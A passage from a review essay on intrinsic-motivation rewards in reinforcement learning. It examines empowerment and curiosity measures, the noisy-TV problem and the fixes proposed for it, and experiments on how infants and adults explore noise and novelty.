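| Random picture at each press | 50 per press, for ever | 1 bit, for ever |

The agent earns a total curiosity reward of about 67 while learning each fixed picture, or about 533 for all eight. It can bring up any of the eight, so its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and remains so even after it has seen every picture a thousand times.

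The random-picture buttons on a noisy TV's remote all do the same thing, so choosing one over another has no detectable effect. But the agent can still choose whether to change the picture, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment, no more than a working light switch would. If it had to press one of these buttons at every step, its empowerment would be 0.

An agent that maximises prediction error would keep watching the static or calling up random pictures, even with nothing left to learn, and "curiosity" is a doubtful name in that case. An agent that maximises empowerment would have no reason to watch static, but it could stay beside the eight fixed channels for ever. "Empowerment" is a doubtful name when the agent controls something so trivial.

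Belikov describes the same problem with a switch that has many settings. An agent could become stuck on it because it is easy to control and gives immediate, predictable feedback. He compares this with the way some people get hooked on computer games. The fixation would then support the psychological comparison, but he gives no evidence that the agent's fixation and the players' have a common cause. He doubts that changing the agent can solve the problem and proposes changing its world instead. If every action uses energy, and low energy makes the agent's movements unreliable, its empowerment falls until it leaves the switch to recharge.

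The way a programmer turns the measure into a reward also affects what the agent does at the remote. An agent rewarded for empowerment itself can sit by the remote without touching it. Belikov also describes a common substitute that uses the agent's actual behaviour. A neural network looks at the observations before and after an action and guesses what the action was. The reward is

r = log₂ q(a | before, after) − log₂ π(a | before)

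where q is the probability the network gives to the action the agent really took, and π is the probability with which the agent's policy chose it. If the agent presses the eight channel buttons at random, π is 1/8 and a good network has a q of 1, so the reward is 3 bits. If the agent always presses the same button, both are 1 and the reward is 0. The substitute therefore encourages the agent to keep changing channels at random.

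### Sensors, horizon and noise

The same place can have very different empowerment depending on what the agent senses. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an open grid and calculated 5-step empowerment around it. When the agent could push the box and sense its position, empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits (about 220 distinguishable outcomes) near it. When the agent could still push the box but not sense it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. By the same reasoning, the eight-channel remote adds nothing to the empowerment of an agent that senses only its own location.

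*Empowerment* gives the everyday example of a person who can turn a page with either the left or the right hand. The two actions have the same outcome if only the visible page counts, but different outcomes if the feeling in the hands counts too.

The designer also chooses n, the horizon. Suppose an agent must choose permanently between a chair with the eight-channel remote and an open floor. With a horizon of one step, the chair gives 3 bits and the floor gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so the chair scores higher. With two steps, the agent can reach 13 places on the floor, which gives 3.70 bits, while the chair still gives 3. If the remote had 1,000 channels, the chair would score higher for every horizon up to 21 steps.

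A longer horizon can make empowerment less useful for choosing between states. In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that 1-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can only stay or go back, to 2.32 bits at an open junction. With 10 steps, it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. Salge and colleagues point out that with 100 steps the agent could get from any cell to any other, so every cell would have the same empowerment and the measure couldn't guide a choice between them. The same thing happens if the agent's sensors record every action it has taken, because every sequence of actions leads to a different observation. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because all-knowing, all-powerful beings would have no reason to prefer one place to another.

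If actions can vary continuously, as a robot's motor commands do, a third choice is how much random noise to add to a simulated world that has none. Without noise, an agent could encode unlimited information in the decimal places of a single command, and its empowerment would be infinite. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little noise. The amount affects how many outcomes count as different.

Psychological wording can hide these choices. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) explains that an agent "need not care about its entire future state", and then introduces a sensor that picks out the parts the agent seeks to control, but the designer chooses those parts.

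### Whether the outcome matters

For Klyubin and colleagues, the main advantage of information theory is that the measure doesn't depend on what actions or states mean. Their example is a creature with eyes that lives in complete darkness. A process that selects for empowerment and penalizes sensors will remove the eyes if the creature can't make light. If the creature can produce a flash and see it, the process will keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

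An empowerment measure can still pick out useful places. Jung and colleagues tested it on a standard problem in which a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid must pick up a passenger and deliver them. They gave the program the rules of movement but no goal. 3-step empowerment was higher around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was on board, around the destination. A programmer would choose the same places as sub-goals. Empowerment is higher there because the taxi can do something extra, which is to pick up or drop off a passenger. A lever with an equally noticeable but pointless effect would raise empowerment just as much.

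*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a numerical example of this, using a version of the measure that counts everything that happens along the way. A person with a robot assistant has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. If the robot helps, the person can reach any one of the goals at any step, or none at all, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible courses of events, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. If the robot instead blocks every goal but leaves a board of seven useless switches working, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 courses of events, or 9 bits. By this measure, the person is much more empowered when the robot blocks every goal and leaves only the useless switches.

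They also prove that a person who can reliably achieve whichever of four separate goals they have must have at least 2 bits of empowerment. Someone with very low empowerment therefore can't reliably achieve whichever of many goals they have, but someone with high empowerment may still be unable to achieve any of them.

### Control and knowledge

Researchers disagree about how closely empowerment is tied to learning. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) claims that an agent that learns an accurate causal model of the world necessarily becomes more empowered, and that becoming more empowered leads to a more accurate model. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) argues that seeking controllable places may improve a model as a side effect, but that seeking control and improving the model are not equivalent aims in general.

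The first half of the strong claim holds in some cases. Suppose each of a remote's two buttons brings up a different picture, and a coin flip at the factory decided which button brings up which. An agent that doesn't know the wiring calculates its empowerment as 0, because as far as it knows, each button is equally likely to bring up either picture. Once it presses a button and learns the wiring, it calculates 1 bit. More generally, Salge and colleagues report that average empowerment calculated with knowledge of the world's state is never lower than empowerment calculated without it. But if the agent learns something that makes no difference to what its actions do, its empowerment stays the same.

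### The alarm and the display

Knowledge and control diverge completely in the environment from Viteri and colleagues where an agent makes one permanent choice between a display and an alarm sensor. A machine's alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to the second, and so on.

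If the agent starts by inspecting the machine, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. If it starts by playing, the display stays on, but the agent learns nothing about the alarm yet. After that, display steps alternate with alarm steps. At a display step, if the display is on, it shows a digit and a colour. The agent chooses the digit, 0 or 1, by which button it presses, and a fair coin flip determines the colour. In both cases, the agent observes at each alarm step whether the alarm is ringing but cannot affect it.

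The agent knows from the start how the display works, so playing with it reveals nothing new. Viteri and colleagues compare the two choices by asking which record of events could be used to simulate the other, and by this standard inspecting is strictly better exploration. Someone with an inspecting agent's record could produce a record with exactly the same probabilities as a playing agent's by choosing buttons, flipping coins for the colours and copying the alarm readings. The reverse is impossible because an alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent, so a playing agent's record can't reliably supply the answer that inspection gives. In the worst case, any method of guessing that answer from the playing agent's record is wrong at least half the time.

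| Objective | Best first action | Where the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Play | Every discount factor between 0 and 1 |
| Count bonus | Play | Totals over 64 steps or more |
| Empowerment | Play | Long-run average, and every discount factor between 0 and 1 |
| Information gain | Inspect | Totals over any fixed number of steps, and every discount factor between 0 and 1 |
| Information gain | Either | Undiscounted total over unlimited time |

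At each display step, a playing agent gets 1 bit of surprise from the random colour, while an inspecting agent gets none from the dark display. The playing agent also gets more surprise from the alarm, because it has less information about the alarm. At the first alarm step, its expected surprise is 0.81 bits, compared with 0.5 bits for the inspecting agent.

The count bonus falls faster at a dark display, which repeats the same observation, than at an active one, which produces more varied observations. Over 64 steps, an inspecting agent can earn a total of at most 18, while an agent that plays and always sets the digit to 1 earns more than 18.2. Over unlimited time, every policy's total is infinite and its average per step is zero, so the bonus no longer favours either choice.

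Empowerment is calculated as it was for the faulty lamp, with different numbers. If the agent sets the digit to 0 and 1 equally often, an active display has an entropy of 2 bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. Once the action is known, only the colour is uncertain, so the empowerment is 1 bit. It is 0 at a dark display and at every alarm step. In the long run, a playing agent averages half a bit per step and an inspecting agent averages zero. The best policies never inspect, whatever fixed number of actions the measure covers.

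Inspection brings 1 bit of information immediately. A playing agent has to wait for the alarm steps, but over unlimited time it also expects to gain 2 bits, which is all there is to learn. After ten silent alarm steps, it gives a later alarm a probability of only about 0.1%. Whether playing is judged worse therefore depends partly on the standard. By average uncertainty, a playing agent learns nearly everything, only later, but by the worst case, which is the standard Viteri and colleagues use, the gap never closes.

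It is also debatable whether choosing the display is a failure of empowerment. Salge and colleagues say they meant the measure to identify good places to be once an agent knows how its surroundings respond, not to guide exploration. They accept that an agent with high empowerment may stay where it is and learn little. An inspecting agent really does lose control of its display, and a faked record of the display would not restore that control. The result is therefore strong evidence against calling an empowerment maximiser curious. It bears on the word "empowerment" only in the way the toggles and the eight channels do, because the control the agent keeps is the power to set a digit that affects nothing else.

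Viteri and colleagues found similar failures for three other objectives, each in its own small world where one action reveals a hidden yes-or-no fact. Under a reward for varied actions and unpredictable transitions, the best policy looks up the fact one time in three. Under a reward for spreading time evenly over states, it never looks. With Diversity Is All You Need, which trains several skills that an observer can tell apart by the states they reach, the agent looks at most half the time. They also proved that information gain always favours strictly better evidence when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each one a nonzero probability.

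They also designed objectives that directly reduce the errors in reconstructing one record from another. On 22 small sets of possible worlds, they compared these objectives with a relative of information gain that rewards squared changes in belief. The version that minimises the average error did better in 18 sets, tied in 2 and did worse in 2. But it did worse in 15 of the 22 sets than a variant that minimises the largest error while earning at least as much of the squared-change reward. They don't claim that their objectives are better in general.

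The proofs about the alarm are also narrower than the table may suggest. They cover only policies that maximise each objective exactly, and the count result applies to one particular way of counting. The result for surprise doesn't extend to every prediction-error reward, or to learning progress. The result for empowerment assumes that the agent fixes its actions in advance and that the measure includes only the last observation. It may not hold if the agent can adjust its actions along the way, or if the measure also includes earlier observations.

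## Experiments on artificial agents: the noisy TV and its repairs

The calculations so far describe agents that maximise their reward exactly. Researchers have also trained agents in front of noisy screens to see whether they get stuck. Newer methods have beaten the scores from the experiments of 2017 to 2022, but researchers still cite those experiments as evidence that the noisy TV affects trained agents. Some of that evidence is weaker than it first appears.

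### Noise that is always in view

Pathak and colleagues sorted the causes of change in an image into three kinds: things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things it doesn't control and that can't affect it (such as leaves in the wind). They designed the Doom agent's reward to ignore only the third kind.

The method first turns each input into 288 numbers, called features. An inverse model uses the features from before and after an action to predict which of the four actions the agent took, and training adjusts the features to make this prediction more accurate. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The reward is proportional to the forward model's squared error. Leaves don't help to identify the agent's action, so training does not favor features that represent them.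 But another driver's vehicle may not help either, so the method may ignore some things that matter to the agent.

To test the method, Pathak and colleagues replaced a fixed 40% of the agent's view with white noise and started the agent 270 steps from the vest. They report in the text that the agent with these features achieved a perfect score, but in a caption they report only that it succeeded "most of the times". A comparison agent that predicted pixels directly did much worse, although it had solved the same task without the noise. They ran each method three times.

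The noise covered the same part of the view wherever the agent went, so it added about the same prediction error in every room, and the agent had nothing to gain by going to a particular room to see it. The test shows that the features kept the noise from drowning out the rest of the reward, but not what the agent would do if it could seek the noise out.

### A television with a remote control

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments on prediction error alone, with no points from the task. With inverse-dynamics features, the agents scored more than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues saw no noisy TV effect in any of these games, so they built an environment to produce one.

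The experiment used a 3D maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. An agent with only the task reward never reached the goal. With a prediction-error reward added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a TV to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed "drastically", both with inverse-dynamics features and with features from a network that kept its random starting weights. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. The paper shows learning curves but gives no figures for the delay.

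Training with an inverse model keeps uncontrollable noise out of the features, but it lets the TV picture in once the agent has a remote control. To infer that the agent pressed the button, the inverse model has to detect that the picture changed. The most direct way is to compare the two pictures, which requires features that differ from one picture to the next. The forward model receives the button press as input but can't predict which picture will appear, so its error never goes away. A frozen random network doesn't filter out uncontrollable noise even without the remote.

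### Looking for a reward that ignores the screen

Later in 2018, two groups proposed rewards that don't depend on predicting the next observation. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used a fixed network with random weights to turn each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the reward. The error should be large for unfamiliar observations and shrink as the second network trains on them. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation, so what the second network has to learn isn't random. This was the reason to expect the method to withstand noise.

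The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. The game had "sticky actions", meaning it sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Random network distillation averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no intrinsic reward and 4,753 for an average human player. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation averaged only 400, because it kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it into the next room, since the game might repeat an earlier action. Randomness in a game's controls can therefore hold an agent's attention as a noisy TV does, even if nobody has put a TV in the game.

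In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) rewarded an agent for observations that take effort to reach. The agent stores observations in a memory that it clears at the start of each attempt. A network estimates whether the agent could get from a stored observation to the current one within a few steps, and the agent earns a bonus if the current observation is more than a few steps from those in memory. Changing the channel takes one step, so in principle a new picture on the TV earns no bonus.

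Savinov and colleagues compared their reachability reward with Pathak and colleagues' prediction-error reward in randomly generated 3D mazes. On the task with the rarest rewards, reachability scored 24.7, or 40.5 if its network kept learning during training, against 11.2 for prediction error and 8.6 for no intrinsic reward. The standard controls for these mazes included a gun, and the prediction-error agent learned to fire it until the ammunition ran out. When the researchers removed the task reward, that agent scored 72 on a measure of maze coverage, well below the 191 of an agent with no reward at all. Taking away the gun raised its score only to 87. Savinov and colleagues suspected that it was now staying close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most. If so, the agent could get stuck even without random noise.

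Savinov and colleagues also put a TV in the lower right quarter of the agent's view. In one version the static changed at every step, and in another it changed only when the agent used a special action. The table gives average scores over 30 runs on an easier maze task.

| Intrinsic reward | No TV | Static changes by itself | Agent changes the static |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
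| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | 23.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 26.2 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Reachability, network trained along the way | 41.6 | 28.2 | 18.9 |
| Bonus for the true area covered | 56.7 | 38.8 | 39.3 |

These results don't fit the usual explanation very well. The agent with no intrinsic reward had no incentive to watch the TV, yet it lost more than half its score. Even the agent that earned a bonus for the true area it covered lost about a third. Much of the damage must therefore come from the noisier view, which made the maze harder to learn, and the scores alone can't show how much came from agents seeking out static. Control over the noise also made almost no difference to the prediction-error agent, which scored 7.7 and 7.6. That agent could fire the gun in every version, which may already have served as a substitute for the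 remote control. The reachability agent whose network trained along the way did worse when it controlled the static, even though its reward was supposed to make switching channels pointless.

### Couch potatoes and dancing with skulls

Savinov and colleagues call the failure "couch-potato" behaviour and write that the agent learns to "entertain itself" by firing. They ask whether channel switching deserves to be called curious and answer, "Maybe, but it is unproductive". They add that people might accept such behaviour in intelligent creatures, but that curiosity need not lead to it.

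Other failures have similar labels. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their random network distillation agent had collected the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls". Their tentative explanation for this apparent thrill-seeking is that dangerous states are hard to reach, so they are rare in the agent's past experience and keep earning a bonus. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then on the third. With further training on the third level, the average distance it covered there fell from 319 to 98. The agent couldn't get past one hard section and could already predict everything before it, so it earned almost no reward. They describe the result as "vaguely analogous to boredom".

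In each of these cases, the same formula produced both the exploration and the failure. Researchers call the prediction-error agent curious when it crosses the maze and a couch potato when it stays at the TV, but it is maximising the same quantity both times. The labels describe how the behaviour looks to a person, but they would mislead as explanations because nothing in the agent switches from curiosity to laziness.

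### Subtracting the noise

The first of the later repairs is the reward from Mavor-Parker and colleagues, which subtracts a predicted variance from the squared error. If e is the squared error for a pixel and v is the predicted variance, their network minimises

e / v + λ log v

where λ is a number that the researchers choose. Predicting a large variance makes the first term smaller but the second one larger. With λ at 1, the best v equals the average squared error, so static stops paying.

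The experiments used simple grid mazes from MiniGrid with four or six rooms. One action did nothing except replace about half of the agent's next observation with random values. Without this noise, agents explored about equally well with plain prediction error and with the new reward, which subtracts predicted noise. With the noise, agents rewarded for plain prediction error explored little, while those given the new reward still visited many different states.

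Random network distillation, which researchers had usually assumed was robust to noise, also failed with it. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can happen. The randomness is now in the second network's input rather than in its target, the fixed network's output. That output is predictable in principle, but if the noise takes a huge number of forms, the second network may never learn the right output for all of them, so each new pattern of static is an unfamiliar observation.

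Another method that seemed safe trains several prediction models and rewards the agent for their disagreement. Once the models have seen enough static, they should all predict the same average and stop disagreeing. This worked in MiniGrid, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues found it unreliable elsewhere. In the games Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders with added noise, their own method did significantly better than every other method they compared, and without the noise it nearly matched plain prediction error.

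Their repair has weaknesses too. The network estimates variance from its current errors, and an error can be large because the pixel is random or because the network hasn't learned to predict it yet. If the variance estimate rises to match the errors before the forecast improves, the reward for something learnable disappears too early. The estimate also depends on λ, because the best v is the average squared error divided by λ. With the value of 0.1 that the researchers used in MiniGrid, the best estimate is ten times too high. They limited the reward to between 0 and 1, partly to compensate for such overestimates.

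### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues ask whether an outcome makes sense afterwards, rather than whether the agent could have predicted it. In their example, someone bets that a die will land on 6 and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but anyone who understands the game can infer that the die landed on a number from 1 to 5, which explains the loss. Such a person therefore has nothing to learn by betting again.

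The agent learns to do something similar with two networks. One takes the situation, the action and the outcome, and produces a summary of what was random. The other reconstructs the outcome from the situation, the action and that summary. The agent earns a reward for the reconstruction error. If the summary were a copy of the outcome, the reconstruction would be perfect and the agent would have no reason to explore. A second term in the reward therefore measures how much the summary depends on the situation and action, and training pushes this dependence towards zero. The summary should then contain only the unpredictable part of the outcome.

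When a fair coin sets the pixel's colour, the summary can record the result, so the reconstruction is exact and the reward vanishes. Where the pixel is always white, the agent can learn the colour from its location, so the reward lasts until it has done so.

Jarrett and colleagues built this into BYOL-Explore, an existing prediction-error method. They report better results than the original on hard Atari games with sticky actions, and the best exploration of Montezuma's Revenge under those conditions at the time. Performance without sticky actions stayed the same. They designed the method for noise that is present everywhere, depends on where the agent is, or is triggered by the agent itself. But the reward reaches zero only once the networks have learned to separate the noise from the rest. A screen of 200 pixels, each set by a fair coin flip, contains 200 bits of randomness. If the summary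 can't hold that much, some error will remain and the agent will still be rewarded for watching the screen.

### Learning progress returns

The two most recent repairs go back to ideas in Schmidhuber's 1991 papers. One is learning progress monitoring, a reward from Hou and colleagues that compares the current model's error with the previous model's predicted error. They say a study of how people explore inspired it.

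They first compared rewards on pairs of handwritten digits, with no agent making choices. A 0 was always followed by the same image of a 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Their reward fell to about zero for both kinds of pair after roughly 150 training steps. The reward from Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps to do so and was higher for the random digits until then, so an agent using it would have preferred them for a time. A newer relative of the reachability reward kept favouring the random digits.

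Hou and colleagues then put agents in a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random noise. In another, an agent that stood idle saw a random photograph instead of the maze. Agents using learning progress monitoring explored the most in both, averaging 1,434 and 1,340 places over ten runs. Their average over all three versions was 1,347.6, which implies about 1,269 places in the version without noise, slightly fewer than the 1,276 reached there by the method related to the reachability reward.

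The clearest evidence about noise that an agent controls comes from the researchers' version of MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

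| Reward | Regions visited without noise | Regions visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The inverse-dynamics features, which had worked despite uncontrollable noise in Doom, did worst once the agent could switch the noise on. The method from Mavor-Parker and colleagues, which was built for this kind of noise, lost 60% of its coverage, while learning progress monitoring lost 12.4%. The lead of learning progress monitoring over disagreement between models is uncertain because its results in the noisy version varied by about 15 percentage points between the five runs. Without noise, it explored less than several older methods.

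Even the remaining 12.4% doesn't show that the noise attracted the agent. The car stands still whenever the extra control is on, so an agent that used it by accident would also cover less ground. Accidental use could also explain part of every other method's loss, but it can't alone explain why some methods lost so much more than others.

### A grid that is half static

Bhaskara and Wang tested their critic, which estimates the error that will remain after learning, on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same picture of 200 black and white pixels. Each cell in the right half showed a new random picture at every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the boundary and took 35,000 steps. Bhaskara and Wang then measured how well its model predicted the pictures in the left half. An untrained model has an error of about 7.1. The table gives averages over five runs,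 along with the share of time agents spent in the learnable left half late in training.

| Reward | Final error on learnable pictures | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation on pictures | 6.84 | 1% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 59% |
| Learning progress from a single observation | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 43% |
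| Random network distillation on locations | 2.22 | 53% |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 71% |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

The two versions of random network distillation use the same formula. The one that received the pictures stayed with the static, while the one that received only the agent's location avoided it. The method's immunity to noise therefore depends on which inputs the designer gives it.

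Learning progress from a single observation did worse than random movement, which fits the earlier calculation showing that static can produce false progress. Bhaskara and Wang point out that random movement is unusually effective on this grid because it has no walls, and would do much worse in a maze.

The critic's estimate for the static came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400, long before the model learned the pictures. The agent still spent 29% of its last 5,000 steps in the noisy half, compared with 5% for an agent that knew the true noise level. Some of that time was accidental, because every agent moved at random on 30% of its steps.

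Time in the learnable half doesn't fully explain how much an agent learned, either. The visit-count agent spent more time there than the random agent but ended with more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the time it kept spending on static, but the random agent spent even more. An agent with a simpler version of the critic, which stored a separate estimate for each cell, reached an error of 1.91 with only 32% of its late steps in the learnable half.

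The comparison also leaves out the methods from Mavor-Parker, Jarrett, Hou and their colleagues. The agents mostly moved to whichever neighbouring cell had the highest average reward so far, without planning ahead. We don't yet know whether the critic works as well with realistic images and long routes.

### One name, opposite behaviour

Bhaskara and Wang call plain prediction error "Curiosity V1", single-observation learning progress "Curiosity V2" and their own method "Curiosity-Critic". On the same grid, the V1 agent spent almost all its time in the static, while the Curiosity-Critic agent spent most of its time outside it. Someone who knew only that an agent had a curiosity reward couldn't have predicted which half of the grid it would be in.

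Researchers also disagree about which formulas count as curiosity. Savinov and colleagues present reachability as a new definition of curiosity. Burda and colleagues call random network distillation an "exploration bonus", but Hou and colleagues list it under "Curiosity", along with the methods that subtract noise or measure disagreement. Hou and colleagues put their own method in a separate category, "Learning Progress", even though Schmidhuber had defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor.

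A defender of the name can reply that this is how a rough model of a trait improves. Someone finds a case where the model fails because it leaves something out, and the next version handles that case. Bhaskara and Wang give this reply some mathematical support by showing that their own reward reduces to plain prediction error if nothing in the world is random. On this view, the 1991 formula was a reasonable approximation for a world without noise, and the noisy TV showed the limit of that approximation. The name "curiosity" would refer to the trait that researchers are trying to capture with all these formulas, and no single formula would have to capture it exactly.

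The reply is good if the repairs are bringing the formulas closer to curiosity in people or animals, but the experiments didn't measure that. A repair succeeded if it led to more points, more places visited or fewer errors in a model. Hou and colleagues took their idea from research on people but compared their agent only with other agents. An engineer has good reason to want an agent that ignores static, whether or not a curious person would ignore it.

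The repairs also aren't successive improvements on one another. Under all of them, static should eventually stop producing reward, but they differ on a TV with eight fixed channels that are new to the agent. Learning progress rewards the agent for each channel until it has learned the picture, while reachability gives no reward because every picture is only one button press away. If a curious person would want to look through the channels, the reachability reward avoids the static but introduces a new mismatch with human curiosity.

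One group proposed testing its repair against an animal. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, an earlier version of their work on subtracting noise, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) suggest that the brain chemical acetylcholine signals how much irreducible noise a mammal expects. They outline a virtual-reality experiment on mice and predict how the signal should behave in it. A positive result would support a functional reading of their formula, since part of it would then correspond to something the brain computes. Scores in mazes and games can't provide that support or show whether people would turn away from the screen.

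## Experiments on people: noise, novelty and control

The case against calling a prediction-error agent curious rests on the premise that a curious person would lose interest in a noisy TV and leave. Writers often state this premise without citing an experiment. In a blog post about their critic, Bhaskara and Wang describe a cat that watches an erratic video for a while, realises that she will never predict the next frame, and walks off. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* makes a similar argument about children, who would risk getting stuck on random patterns such as raindrops if they attended only to the most surprising events. These are reasonable guesses, but the relevant experiments have produced mixed results.

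### Infants and moderate surprise

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed infants of 7 and 8 months a series of short animations in which a patterned box rose and fell repeatedly, sometimes revealing a toy and sometimes nothing. The probability that the toy appeared was fixed within each animation but varied across animations from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05. Each animation continued until the infant looked away for more than a second. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the probability of each new event from counts of what the infant had already seen, and measured the event's complexity as its surprise in bits.

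Infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very unsurprising or very surprising, and least likely at about 1.25 bits of surprise. The effect was small in the first experiment, where an increase of one standard deviation in squared complexity, which measures how far an event's complexity is from the average, raised the chance of looking away by 5% (p = 0.049). In a second experiment, where toys popped out of three boxes in sequence, the same increase raised it by 31%, or by 43% when the model also accounted for which toy tended to follow which.

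Kidd and colleagues suggest that a very surprising event may be a sign of something unlearnable, but a single surprising event is different from endless noise. If a toy appears at random half the time, nobody can do better than guess, yet each reveal carries about 1 bit, close to the level that held infants' attention best. In the one-box animations, an event of 4 bits has a probability of 1/16, so it can only be a rare exception, and an infant who looks away at that point is leaving a mostly predictable box. The experiment is good evidence that infants prefer moderate surprise, but that preference alone would not turn them away from a fair coin, which is moderately surprising on every flip.

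Information gain is a better guide than surprise to when infants look away. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, summarise an experiment that some of them published in 2020. Infants watched unfamiliar sequences of events that were partly random but had a pattern to learn. They tended to keep looking while information gain was high and to look away when there was little left to learn. An infant driven by surprise alone would have had less reason to look away, since the events never became fully predictable. But the sequences were learnable, so the infants may have looked away because they had finished learning, rather than because they had recognised something as unlearnable.

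### Adults guessing where a character will hide

In Poli and colleagues' own experiment, 55 young adults played an online game with three cartoon characters. The player picked a character, which hid behind a long hedge, and then clicked where it might reappear. Good guesses earned nothing, and players could switch characters whenever they liked. Each character's position varied at random around a centre. One character had a wide scatter and a centre that seldom moved, another had a narrow scatter and a centre that moved often, and the third was in between. The game ended once any character had hidden 35 times.

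Players were more likely to stay with a character while their predictions were improving, as estimated by a model of each player's learning. An increase of one standard deviation in this learning progress lowered the chance of switching by about 12% (95% confidence interval 4% to 20%). When players switched, an increase of one standard deviation in a character's novelty multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.39, while the same increase in expected learning progress multiplied them by 1.27. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on.

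The players' errors fell over time for two of the characters but not for the one with the widest scatter, which was also the character they liked least. That fits the premise about the noisy TV fairly well. But the researchers report how much players liked each character, not how often they chose it, so some players may have spent a lot of time on the noisiest one. They also excluded four people who played with only one character throughout, which is sensible in a study of switching but would have removed anyone fixated on the noisy character.

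The measure of progress has a weakness similar to that of the single-flip reward. It compares the error on each trial with the error on the trial before, so if a character lands far from the expected spot and then happens to land near it, the drop in error counts as progress even though the player has learned nothing. Some of the tendency to stay may therefore be a response to lucky guesses.

Earlier results on adults were mixed. Poli and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb in which people chose freely among 64 games and reported how much they were improving. Their reports didn't predict what they chose next, though Poli and colleagues point out that people may be poor judges of their own improvement. The participants moved from easier games to harder ones and generally preferred games they hadn't tried. In 2021, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues concluded that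 people do monitor learning progress when they explore out of curiosity.

### Fifty random pictures

The strongest evidence against the premise comes from Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. They built a maze of 61 states, each represented by a picture on a computer screen, with a region that works much like a noisy TV. Three of the pictures were goals worth money. Each of the others had three grey disks below it, and clicking on a disk brought up another picture.

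Six pictures formed a route to a goal. Two others were traps, and the only way out of them led back to the start of the route. The remaining 50 pictures were the noisy region. At the fourth picture on the route, one disk led to one of these 50 at random. From there, one disk always led back to the route, and the other two led to another random picture from the 50. The region contained no money. Whichever disk a person clicked first at the fourth picture became the one that led to the noisy region, so that everyone would enter it at least once.

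Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they would receive a goal's value each time they reached it. But they all reached the same goal every time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million. The researchers chose this goal's value at random for each participant. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found a 2-franc goal, 19 a 3-franc goal and 17 a 4-franc goal.

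During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps but spent more of their time among the random pictures. The share of their steps in the noisy region was 7 to 20 percentage points higher in the second half of that search than in the first half. People clicking at random would have had no reason to shift from the traps to the noise.

After the first search, the three groups had different reasons to explore. People who had found 2 francs knew that better goals existed, so they had reason to keep looking, while those who had found 4 francs knew that there was nothing better. As expected, the 2-franc group searched longest and spent the largest share of its time among the random pictures. But its searches didn't get shorter from the second to the fifth, although an ideal agent seeking information gain would have worked out the structure and explored less. The data were 3.7 times as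 likely if there was no trend as if there was one, which is moderate evidence from only 21 people.

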